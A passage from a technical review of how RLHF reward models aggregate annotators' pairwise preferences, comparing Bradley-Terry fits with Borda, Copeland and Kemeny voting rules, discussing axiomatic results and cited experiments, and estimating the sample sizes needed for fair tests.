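This failure comes from tying scores to features. It can't occur when each item has its own free score, comparisons are balanced and every annotator has a consistent ranking. If everyone prefers a to b, anyone who prefers b to a third item also prefers a to that item. Item a therefore wins at least as many comparisons as b against every other item, and it wins all the comparisons between the two. It has more wins in total, so both Borda and the Bradley-Terry fit rank it above b.

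Features do not always restrict the scores of a short list either. Two features can give three responses any scores, up to a constant, unless the responses lie on a straight line in feature space. A reward model typically has thousands of features, which could easily separate the responses to one prompt, but the same weights must also work for every other prompt.

### A Copeland rule that can score new responses

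The same paper shows that training only on the majority winner of each pair satisfies pairwise majority consistency but can still violate Pareto optimality. Every linear method that uses only these winners can rank a response below one that everyone considers worse. Such a method treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so when it can't agree with both, it may contradict the unanimous one.

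The paper therefore proposes leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. At least one such ranking always exists, because each annotator's own ranking qualifies. Among the responses that come first in any of these rankings, the rule picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills second place in the same way and continues down the list.

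The method satisfies both axioms. It also ranks a majority's first choice first, and moving the winning response up in someone's ranking never makes that response lose. A computer can find the order by solving a series of small linear programs. In the example with R, G and B, if the features allow all six orders, the result is the ordinary Copeland order B, R, G.

The result is also easier to defend than a standard reward model's, because anyone can check each step. But many different weights usually fit the order of the listed responses, and they can rank new responses differently. The rule doesn't determine which to use. The method also needs the majority preference for every pair of responses in the training data, but ordinary RLHF data don't compare responses to different prompts. The authors suggest estimating the missing preferences. They present the method as theory and don't test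 it on language models.

Kemeny seems easier to adapt, because the rule can choose the possible order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The paper shows that this version of Kemeny can also violate Pareto optimality, although the ordinary rule never does.

### More flexible rewards and more even data

A more flexible reward model does not always solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail, even with only three annotators, if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its weights.

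The examples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. The polynomial construction uses 4 responses for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The neural network construction uses 27 responses when the hidden layer has two units and about 1.5 million when it has 100. Smaller examples may exist, but these proofs give little reason to expect the problem when a large network scores six responses to one prompt.

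In feature space, the difference between two compared responses has a direction and a length. Longer differences and more common directions have more influence on the fitted weights, as in the example with X, Y and Z. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards trained with the Bradley-Terry loss satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different preferences. This guarantee also covers responses that nobody compared.

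Developers can easily make the differences equal in length by rescaling each one before calculating the loss, but covering directions evenly is much harder with thousands of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions, or collecting more of them, but they don't prove that a particular reweighting works or show how many comparisons it would need.

Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* refers generally to recovering "the axiomatic guarantees", and Dong and colleagues cite the work as showing that reweighting can enforce both axioms. The later version of the paper proves only the Pareto result and gives a counterexample for majority consistency. It also questions whether majority consistency is desirable here. If two groups want different weights,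 the axiom requires following the larger group completely, even when the split is 51% to 49% and a compromise might serve both better.

Better features can reveal disagreements as well as help resolve them. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into the *embedding loss*, which comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and the *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that no set of scores can match, such as cycles.

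Their example is the cycle from earlier, in which each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with the next. If the first and third responses have the same features, preferences between that pair and the second response average to 50–50, which hides the cycle. All the avoidable loss, about 0.057 per comparison, is then embedding loss. If all three responses have different features, the embedding loss is zero, but the best scores are still equal, so the agreement cost is 0.057.

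Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data and in datasets of jokes, sushi preferences and chatbot responses. As they used more features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest with an intermediate number of features, and they conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse.

The decomposition doesn't support this conclusion. If the larger set of features contains all the information in the smaller one, an unrestricted model can do just as well without using the additions, so its lowest possible loss on the same data can't rise. An increase must have another cause, such as incomplete training, noisy estimates or the limit on reward gaps in the paper's theory. The decomposition is still useful for diagnosis, because better features can reduce the embedding loss but can't make incompatible preferences fit a single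 score.

### Copeland and Kemeny as loss functions

Developers could also state a voting rule by building it into the loss function. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two losses that can train a neural network in place of the Bradley-Terry loss. If Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's, the losses for one comparison are:

Kemeny loss = σ(−Δ/τ)

Copeland loss = −tanh(k(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2)Δ²

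The constants τ and k control how sharply the loss changes when the order of the two scores flips, and λ keeps the scores finite. When τ is very small, the Kemeny loss is close to 1 if the scores contradict the comparison and close to 0 if they agree. Adding it up over all comparisons gives the number of contradictions, which the Kemeny rule minimises.

The theorem for the Kemeny loss covers whole rankings. As τ approaches zero, the scores that minimize the loss approach scores that rank the responses in a Kemeny order, or in the best order the model can produce if its features rule out a Kemeny order. The proof assumes that the limiting scores contain no ties and that training finds the minimizing scores, which may be difficult. For example, if τ is 1 and the scores put a pair in the wrong order by 5 points, the gradient of the Kemeny loss is only about 1/150 as large as that of the Bradley-Terry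 loss.

The main theorem for the Copeland loss covers only one pair. It shows that the best scores put the majority's choice first, which is also true of the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair. A second theorem shows that a smoothed Copeland count approaches an ordinary one, but the count is of items with lower fitted scores. The theorem doesn't show that the fitted scores follow the Copeland order of the annotators' preferences.

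Over a whole list, the Copeland loss implements rules other than Copeland's. Suppose comparisons are balanced and each item has a free score. If k is large and λ is close to zero, each pair adds its majority margin to the total when the scores agree with the majority and subtracts it when they don't. Maximising that total gives the Kemeny order. If λ is large, the scores stay close together, the tanh term is nearly linear, and the best scores follow the Borda order. Copeland counts a 5–0 majority the same as a 3–2 majority, but the loss gives the 5–0 majority more weight in both cases.

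For the uneven cycle from earlier, the Copeland rule returns a three-way tie, but the Copeland loss with a large k and a tiny λ is lowest for the two tied Kemeny orders.

An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences over 5, 7 and 9 items, fitting each item's score as a free parameter. Some preferences had a clear order, some were nearly tied and some formed cycles. The Kemeny loss produced rankings much closer to the Kemeny order than Bradley-Terry did. The Copeland loss usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, while Bradley-Terry often missed it in cycles and near-ties. When the simulation mixed groups with different preferences, Bradley-Terry also often failed to choose a Condorcet winner.

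Bradley-Terry's ranking reportedly stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences had a clear order. This is surprising because the two methods agree when a single set of scores explains all the win probabilities. The simulated probabilities may not have fit a single set of scores, or the model may not have been fully fitted. Since the tests used no text and gave every item its own score, they don't show how models trained with these losses would score new responses.

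The paper's summary of axioms needs correcting too. It lists Kemeny with linear rewards as satisfying Pareto optimality, contrary to the proof in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. It also lists Kemeny as always choosing a Condorcet winner but not always choosing a majority's first choice. Both entries can't be right, because any item that a majority ranks first is a Condorcet winner.

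### Ranking first, then training a reward model

A simpler way to combine the two approaches is to use them in separate steps. For each training prompt, annotators compare every pair of responses on a short list the same number of times. Developers then rank the responses with a voting rule they have announced in advance, including how it treats ties. They train a reward model on these rankings, for example by treating each response as preferred to every response ranked below it.

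Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing each pair's votes with the majority's choice. This is similar to labeling each pair from the announced ranking, except that only the majority labels can form a cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the ranking's labels reproduces that ranking if each response has its own free score and the fit includes a small penalty.

This hybrid makes the first two kinds of transparency possible for the training data. Anyone can check the rankings and object to the rule. The reward model remains opaque, but developers can test it against the rule. They can collect comparisons for some new prompts, rank the responses with that rule, and report how often the reward model gives the same order.

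Like majority labels, the hybrid loses information about how strongly the annotators agreed. For R, G and B, the Copeland order gives the same three labels as before, so with the same penalty B again scores 1.76 more than R. If the two responses were equally likely before training and the penalty constant β is 0.1, training makes B about 44 million times as likely as R. The size of that ratio comes from the penalty on the scores, not from how strongly anyone prefers B.

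Whether this matters depends on how developers use the reward model. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model mainly needs *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks responses in the same order as their true utilities. Since nobody can observe true utilities, they measure how often the model's order agrees with the annotators' choices. If the list of responses is fixed and each response can take any score, maximising this agreement is the same as applying the Kemeny rule. The Bradley-Terry loss also trains the model to predict how often each response will win, which may be harder.

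A system that generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score only needs the scores to be in the right order. Reinforcement learning with a Kullback-Leibler penalty also depends on the size of the differences between rewards. Doubling every reward preserves the order but squares the odds between two responses that were equally likely before training, so odds of 22,000 to 1 would become about 485 million to 1.

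Sun and colleagues tested a classifier trained to predict, from a response alone, whether it had won its comparison. If the comparisons were balanced and each response had its own freely fitted score, the classifier would estimate win rates and rank the responses in Borda order.

The experiments used six language models, two datasets from Anthropic and an existing reward model as a simulated annotator. Each trained model was then tested on picking the best of 500 responses. The classifier generally did better than a Bradley-Terry reward model, especially when many labels were wrong, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. This suggests that a reward model can lose information about win probabilities and still choose well from a list. Since the test used only the order of the scores, it doesn't show whether the gaps between them would be suitable for reinforcement learning.

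The same study also found that reward models improved when annotators compared responses to different prompts as well as responses to the same prompt, particularly when the responses to each prompt were very similar. The hybrid can't use those comparisons if it ranks each prompt's responses separately.

Using the vote shares as labels would preserve more information, but it would undo the ranking, because the Bradley-Terry fit would put R first again.

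Developers can instead use the votes to set the score gaps between neighbours in the announced order. Adding one imaginary win to each side turns 3–2 into 4–3 and 5–0 into 6–1. The logarithms of these ratios give a gap of 0.29 between B and R and 1.79 between R and G, so the target scores are 2.08 for B, 1.79 for R and 0 for G. Training a reward model to predict these scores would preserve the Copeland order, and the gap between B and R would correspond to odds of about 18 to 1 instead of 44 million to 1. This works only if each response beats the next one by majority. Developers also choose the number of imaginary wins and should publish it with the rule.

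## What small experiments can establish

The worked examples prove that voting rules and a Bradley-Terry fit can rank the same responses differently. They don't show how often this happens with real prompts, or which choice people prefer when it does. Those questions require experiments, and most so far are small. A small experiment can settle some claims completely, but showing that one method is better on average takes far more data.

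### Claims that a small test can settle

One exception is enough to refute a claim that something always holds. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) uses the example with R, G and B, under different letters, to refute the claim that Elo ratings always put a Condorcet winner first. Elo ratings fitted to all the results at once are Bradley-Terry scores. Having more than five voters wouldn't strengthen the refutation, but the example can't show how common such cases are. The same goes for Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment with a single prompt about colours.

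If a problem is small enough, researchers can also check every possible case. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, did this for rankings of language models by their answers to test questions. A model beats another on a question if it is right and the other is wrong. If both are right or both are wrong, they tie. In this example, three models answer eight questions:

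| Number of questions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right |

Model 1 gets six questions right, model 2 gets five and model 3 gets two. Model 1 also beats model 2 by 3 to 2 and model 3 by 6 to 2. But a Bradley-Terry fit that ignores ties ranks model 2 first, with a 50.7% chance of beating model 1. Ignoring ties leaves unequal numbers of comparisons: five between models 1 and 2, eight between models 1 and 3, and three between models 2 and 3. If each tie counted as half a win for both models, the fit would rank the models by accuracy.

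Hariri and colleagues then checked all 6,434 possible datasets with three models and at most seven questions. In 1,506 of them, the models had different accuracies and the Bradley-Terry fit had a unique finite solution. The accuracy and Bradley-Terry rankings agreed in all 1,506, so a disagreement under these conditions requires at least eight questions. This result has no sampling error because the search covered every possible dataset. Repeating the same eight questions a million times wouldn't remove the disagreement, because it would multiply every count by the same number.

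A small sample can also reveal a very large effect. Suppose two methods pick different winners on ten prompts, and new annotators prefer the first method's choice on all ten. If the methods were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided in either direction would be 1 in 512. Significance at the 5% level requires at least nine wins out of ten. A method that is better in 95% of such cases would reach that threshold about 91% of the time, compared with about 5% for a method that is better in 60% of them.

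Developers choosing a method usually want to know which one works better on average across their users' prompts, the people whose preferences matter, and the models they might train. A test can support an answer only if it samples all three, so using a thousand prompts doesn't make up for having a single language model judge them all.

### Confounds

A fair test changes only the ranking method. In Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulation, some methods also determined which pairs were compared, so better pairing could explain their lead. In some of the tournament studies, the judge saw more of each output when it made comparisons than when it gave separate scores. Yao and colleagues avoided both problems by applying Copeland, Elo and Bradley-Terry to the same judgments of the same answers.

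A simulation can favour one method, because its designer decides how the simulated annotators choose. If the simulator draws comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model, a Bradley-Terry fit starts with the correct formula. All the methods then converge on the same order as data accumulate, so the simulation can only compare how quickly they do so. If the simulator instead makes every comparison wrong with the same probability, it favours Kemeny. A simulation can show how the methods behave under its assumptions, but evidence about real annotators has to come from their choices.

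The choice of measure can also determine the result in advance. If researchers count how often a method finds the Condorcet winner in its own data, Copeland scores 100% by definition. If they measure distance from the Kemeny order, Kemeny makes no errors. Such tests are useful for checking how well one method approximates another. For example, Lanctot and colleagues' Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) minimises a smoothed count of contradicted comparisons, using the same formula as An and colleagues' Kemeny loss. They tested it on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of elections and other preference data. When there was a Condorcet winner, SCO put it first in 92% to 100% of cases on lists of up to 500 items, but in only 56% on longer lists. On lists of up to ten items, its average distance from the Kemeny order was at most 4.3% of pairs. These figures show that SCO approximates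 Kemeny well on short lists, but not that the Kemeny order serves people better.

On balanced comparisons, Borda and an unregularised Bradley-Terry fit must give the same order if the fit has a finite solution. If the orders differ, there is a fault or an undisclosed difference in the set-up, such as the handling of ties.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) reports a result that needs this check. Language-model judges compared summaries from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings, and gave a probability for each choice. For most judges and criteria, a Bradley-Terry fit to these probabilities agreed better with the human ratings than their averages did. But averaging a summary's probabilities against all the others is a Borda count with fractional wins, so the two methods should have agreed equally well with the ratings if both used every pair equally and the fit was complete. The improvement must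 therefore have another cause, such as unequal comparisons, the handling of presentation order or an incomplete fit.

The paper also reports tests of a "hard" version of the fit, which keeps only the direction of each preference. With one verdict on every pair, it gives the Copeland order. For one judge, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.361 for the hard version and 0.332 for the version that used probabilities. The hard version generally helped more when a judge's choices contained more cycles. If the comparisons were balanced, this test compares Copeland with Borda, even though both methods have Bradley-Terry in their names.

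### How many prompts a fair test needs

Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right. Over ten prompts, random guessing has a 35% chance of getting at least one order exactly right. On each prompt, it also has a one in six chance of getting at most one of the six pairs wrong, which can look impressive in an example. An experiment therefore needs many prompts before the number of exact matches is much evidence of how well a method works.

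Beating chance is also too low a bar. Any sensible method does that, and two sensible methods usually pick the same winner. Only the prompts where their choices differ can show which one is better. Suppose that happens on 10% of prompts, and one method's choice is better in 60% of those cases. The number of differing prompts needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is roughly

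n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

Since only one prompt in ten counts, the researchers need about 1,940 prompts in all. The table shows how this number depends on the size of the advantage.

| Share of differing prompts won by the better method | Differing prompts needed | All prompts, if 10% differ | Advantage over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 7,830 | 1 point |
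| 60% | 194 | 1,940 | 2 points |
| 70% | 47 | 470 | 4 points |
| 80% | 20 | 200 | 6 points |

Yao and colleagues' main test covered 120 mathematics problems. If two methods picked different answers on 10% of them, only those 12 problems would count toward the comparison, and one method would have to win at least 10 for a significant result. A method that wins 60% of such problems in the long run would reach that threshold about 8% of the time. A 7 to 5 result is compatible with a useful advantage for either method, so it shouldn't be read as evidence that they are equally good.

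Unreliable labels make a real advantage look smaller. Suppose one method picks the better response on 80% of the differing prompts, but a single annotator recognises the better response only two times in three. The annotator will then favour that method 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time, and the researchers will need 194 differing prompts instead of 20. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raises the share to 64%, so the researchers need only about 92. This works when the annotators' mistakes are independent. If the annotators have different preferences, the researchers first have to decide what "better" means.

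Comparing more methods also takes more data. Five methods form ten pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level gives ten chances of a false positive. One simple correction is to test each pair at the 0.5% level, which raises the number of differing prompts needed from 194 to about 330.

### Why more seeds don't help enough

Researchers often repeat a simulation with hundreds of random seeds, which changes the random draws but not the underlying prompts or people. Suppose a method's advantage varies between prompts with a standard deviation of a, and between seeds on the same prompt with a standard deviation of b. With P prompts and S seeds for each, the variance of the average advantage is

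a²/P + b²/(PS).

Adding seeds shrinks only the second term. If a and b are both 10 percentage points, 20 prompts with one seed each give a standard error of 3.2 points. Using 100 seeds per prompt reduces it only to 2.2 points. Using 200 prompts with one seed each reduces it to 1.0 point and takes a tenth as many runs as the 100-seed design.

Labels from the same annotator are correlated because that person's tastes affect all of their answers. Suppose 20 people each supply 100 labels, and the correlation between two labels from the same person is 0.05. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 2,000 labels contain about as much information as 336 independent ones. Collecting more labels from the same 20 people helps less and less, and it doesn't make the group more representative of the model's users.

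Results from short lists also vary a lot. Hariri and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups from 20 language models and measured how well a ranking from one attempt per question agreed with the ranking from 80 attempts. For the best method on one mathematics contest, the average Kendall's τ was about 0.77 with groups of five and 0.78 with groups of fifteen, but the standard deviation between groups was 0.21 with five models and 0.06 with fifteen. A result from a single group of five could therefore look excellent or poor depending on which models were in it.

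### Seventy-two methods on the same mathematics answers

In their main study, Hariri and colleagues ranked the 20 language models with 72 methods, including Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and several Bradley-Terry variants. The models answered 30 questions from each of four mathematics contests, attempting each question 80 times. The researchers treated the ranking by average accuracy over all attempts as the correct one.

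With all 80 attempts, most methods came close to that ranking. The average τ was 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the contest, and 19 to 34 methods reproduced the ranking exactly. The plain Bradley-Terry fit, which ignored ties, reproduced it in one of the four contests. Borda and Copeland never did, though their τ was never below 0.85. When the researchers pooled all 120 questions, Kemeny matched the accuracy order exactly.

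These results don't show which way of combining preferences is better. Davidson's variant of Bradley-Terry, which includes ties, matched the accuracy order every time, but the measure of success guaranteed that match. The variant's score equations depend on each model's wins plus half its ties, and in these balanced data that total gives the accuracy order.

The methods also used the shared answers differently. Bradley-Terry compared the models on every attempt, while the voting rules treated each question as one voter and ranked the models by how many of their 80 attempts were right. Copeland therefore treated a win of 80 correct attempts to 0 on a question the same as a win of 41 to 40. A difference between the Copeland and Bradley-Terry results could come from this step instead of the final ranking rule.

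With only one attempt per question, Borda, Copeland and average accuracy all had a τ of 0.865 on the pooled questions. They again had to tie, because when each answer is either right or wrong, one model beats another on more questions exactly when it has more correct answers. Rao–Kupper, another Bradley-Terry variant that allows ties, reached 0.860. With 20 models, reversing the order of a single pair would change τ by more than twice that difference.

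The study is good evidence that the choice of ranking method often matters little when data are plentiful and there is a clear standard of correctness. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, where people may disagree about what a good response is. The study also ranked models across many questions, whereas RLHF ranks several responses to the same prompt.

### One judge and 634 papers

In *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to compare research papers by their titles and abstracts. They tested it on 634 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The model compared roughly 10,000 pairs of papers, about 5% of all possible pairs. The researchers used eight methods to turn the same judgments into rankings, then checked the rankings against human reviewers' average scores.

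The table shows five of the methods. The rank correlation covers the whole list, while the top-20 score measures how well a ranking fills its first 20 places with papers above the acceptance threshold.

| Method | Rank correlation | Top-20 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.409 | 0.708 |
| Regularised Bradley-Terry | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Bradley-Terry, averaged over plausible scores | 0.412 | 0.631 |
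| Thurstone–Mosteller | 0.409 | 0.606 |
| PageRank | 0.409 | 0.541 |

Thurstone–Mosteller resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed noise. PageRank scores papers by treating the comparisons as links in a network. Zheng and colleagues preferred the plain Bradley-Terry fit because it had the best average over eight measures. Its lead came mainly from the top-20 score, and the rank correlations were almost identical.

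The top-20 score looks too noisy to be conclusive. The plain and regularised fits make the same assumption about comparisons, and regularisation slightly improved the correlation over the whole list, yet their top-20 scores differed by 0.12. A few papers moving into or out of the top 20 could explain this gap, and the study gives no confidence intervals for it.

An important strength of this test is that the reviewers' scores didn't come from the judge or from any of the ranking methods. But it didn't include Borda, Copeland or Kemeny. It also ranked a long list from few comparisons, and adjusting for the strength of opponents matters more there than on a short list with every pair compared. For RLHF, the results are more relevant to ranking a large pool of items than to choosing among six responses.

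### Agents, games and a change of winner

The third study, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026), is closer to ranking a short list. It ranked eight agents by comparing two at a time on a task. One experiment used 50 simulated tasks, and another used published results from 57 Atari video games. In both, the methods updated their rankings over 10,000 comparisons, and the researchers repeated the process with 100 seeds. The table shows how many of the 28 pairs of agents were in the wrong order, averaged over the whole run.

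| Method | Simulated tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.06 | 7.27 |
| Bradley-Terry fit (batch Elo) | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| SCO | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Copeland | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Ranked pairs | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Ranking by average score was the best method on the simulated tasks and the worst on Atari, so anyone choosing a method from the simulation alone would have picked the worst one for Atari. Average scores ran from 0 to 100 on every task in both experiments, but the simulator gave all scores the same amount of noise, while the noise in the Atari data differed between games and agents.

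Bradley-Terry did better than the voting rules on the simulated tasks, even though the simulated rankings came from a Mallows model, for which Kemeny is the best estimator. One likely reason is that the higher-scoring of two agents won more reliably when the gap in their average scores was larger, as Bradley-Terry assumes. On Atari, SCO did better than Bradley-Terry, and its lead was larger on a measure that concentrates on the top three agents, where its error was 0.019 and Bradley-Terry's was 0.033.

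The Atari games have no known true ranking. In its place, Lanctot and colleagues used the Kemeny order, which contradicts the fewest pairwise results in the 57 games' rankings. SCO minimises a smoothed version of the same count, so the measure favoured it. The narrow confidence intervals don't remove this problem, because they come from resampling results for the same eight agents and 57 games.

SCO, Copeland and Bradley-Terry drew agents uniformly at random, but the maximal-lottery method chose them according to its current strategy, which may partly explain its higher error. The experiment also used 10,000 comparisons among eight agents, an average of 357 per pair, which is far more than RLHF developers usually collect for one prompt. The results suggest that, with this much data, choosing between Copeland and Bradley-Terry changes the order of less than one pair in the ranking.

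### Predicting games instead of matching a rule

The 2025 paper on SCO includes a test with a more independent measure. Lanctot and colleagues used data from 52,958 people who played 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players. They used about 28,000 games to rank the players and predicted the finishing order in another 3,000, repeating this for 50 random splits of the data.

Each game has 21 pairs of players. On average, SCO got 8.10 of them wrong, while Elo and Copeland each got 8.34 wrong, a difference of about one percentage point. Guessing would get 10.5 wrong. Even this small difference may slightly overstate SCO's advantage, because 8.10 was the lowest point on a curve that later rose, and the researchers found it using the test games.

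A second version of SCO, which uses a different loss, did slightly better still, with 8.05 wrong pairs. Like Bradley-Terry, this version doesn't put the Condorcet winner first in the five-voter example, so a guarantee about Condorcet winners can't explain the improvement in prediction.

The team also simulated tournaments among 20 players, with four in each game. The two versions of SCO had the lowest errors when at least 59% of pairs had never met, although Elo was about as good when players met at random. Both experiments used sparse data, and neither included people with conflicting preferences about the same response. The results support trying an SCO-like loss when many pairs have not been compared, but this problem doesn't arise with short lists where every pair is compared.

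### A decisive experiment

A better test for RLHF would start with about 2,000 prompts sampled from real use and four responses to each from the model developers want to tune. Five annotators would each compare all six pairs of responses for every prompt, for a total of 60,000 comparisons. Every method would receive the same comparisons. Before looking at the results, the researchers would fix the rules for ties, the amount of regularisation and the main comparison between methods.

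On these balanced data, Borda should agree with Bradley-Terry fitted with a small, equal penalty on every score, so the researchers can compare the two to check their code. The main comparison would then be between Bradley-Terry and Copeland, with Kemeny and maximal lotteries as further options. The researchers could repeat the analysis with one, three and five annotators per pair by leaving out some of the labels. With one annotator per pair, Copeland should also agree with Borda, so any advantage can appear only with three or five.

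Testing the effect of list size would require a separate experiment. Eight responses have 28 pairs, so another 500 prompts with five annotators would take 70,000 comparisons. That would bring the total to 130,000, which is smaller than the Community Alignment dataset. Methods may disagree more often on longer lists, in which case 500 prompts could be enough. A pilot can measure the disagreement rate before the full experiment.

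For each prompt where two methods chose different winners, annotators who took no part in the original comparisons would say which winner is better and rate both. The researchers should report the majority's choice and the average rating separately, because a test based only on majorities favours Copeland when a minority feels strongly. With 200 such prompts and five annotators for each, this step adds only 1,000 comparisons.

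A method that picks better responses from a list won't necessarily produce a better language model. To test this, the researchers would also have to train a reward model on each method's rankings and use each reward model to tune a copy of the same starting model. They would keep everything else equal, including how far each copy moves from the starting model. Otherwise, a method could look better just because its larger score gaps changed the model more during training. New annotators would then compare the tuned models' answers to new prompts.

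This last stage needs several training runs per method and more than one starting model. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points. Adding test prompts can't remove the variation between runs. The true difference may also be smaller than 4 points when the rankings agree on 90% of the training prompts.

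Researchers could make the effect easier to detect by training mostly on prompts where the methods disagree. That would show whether the choice of method can change a tuned model, but it would exaggerate the benefit on ordinary data. To estimate the average benefit, they would still need to train on a representative set of prompts, probably much larger than the 2,000 used to compare the rankings.
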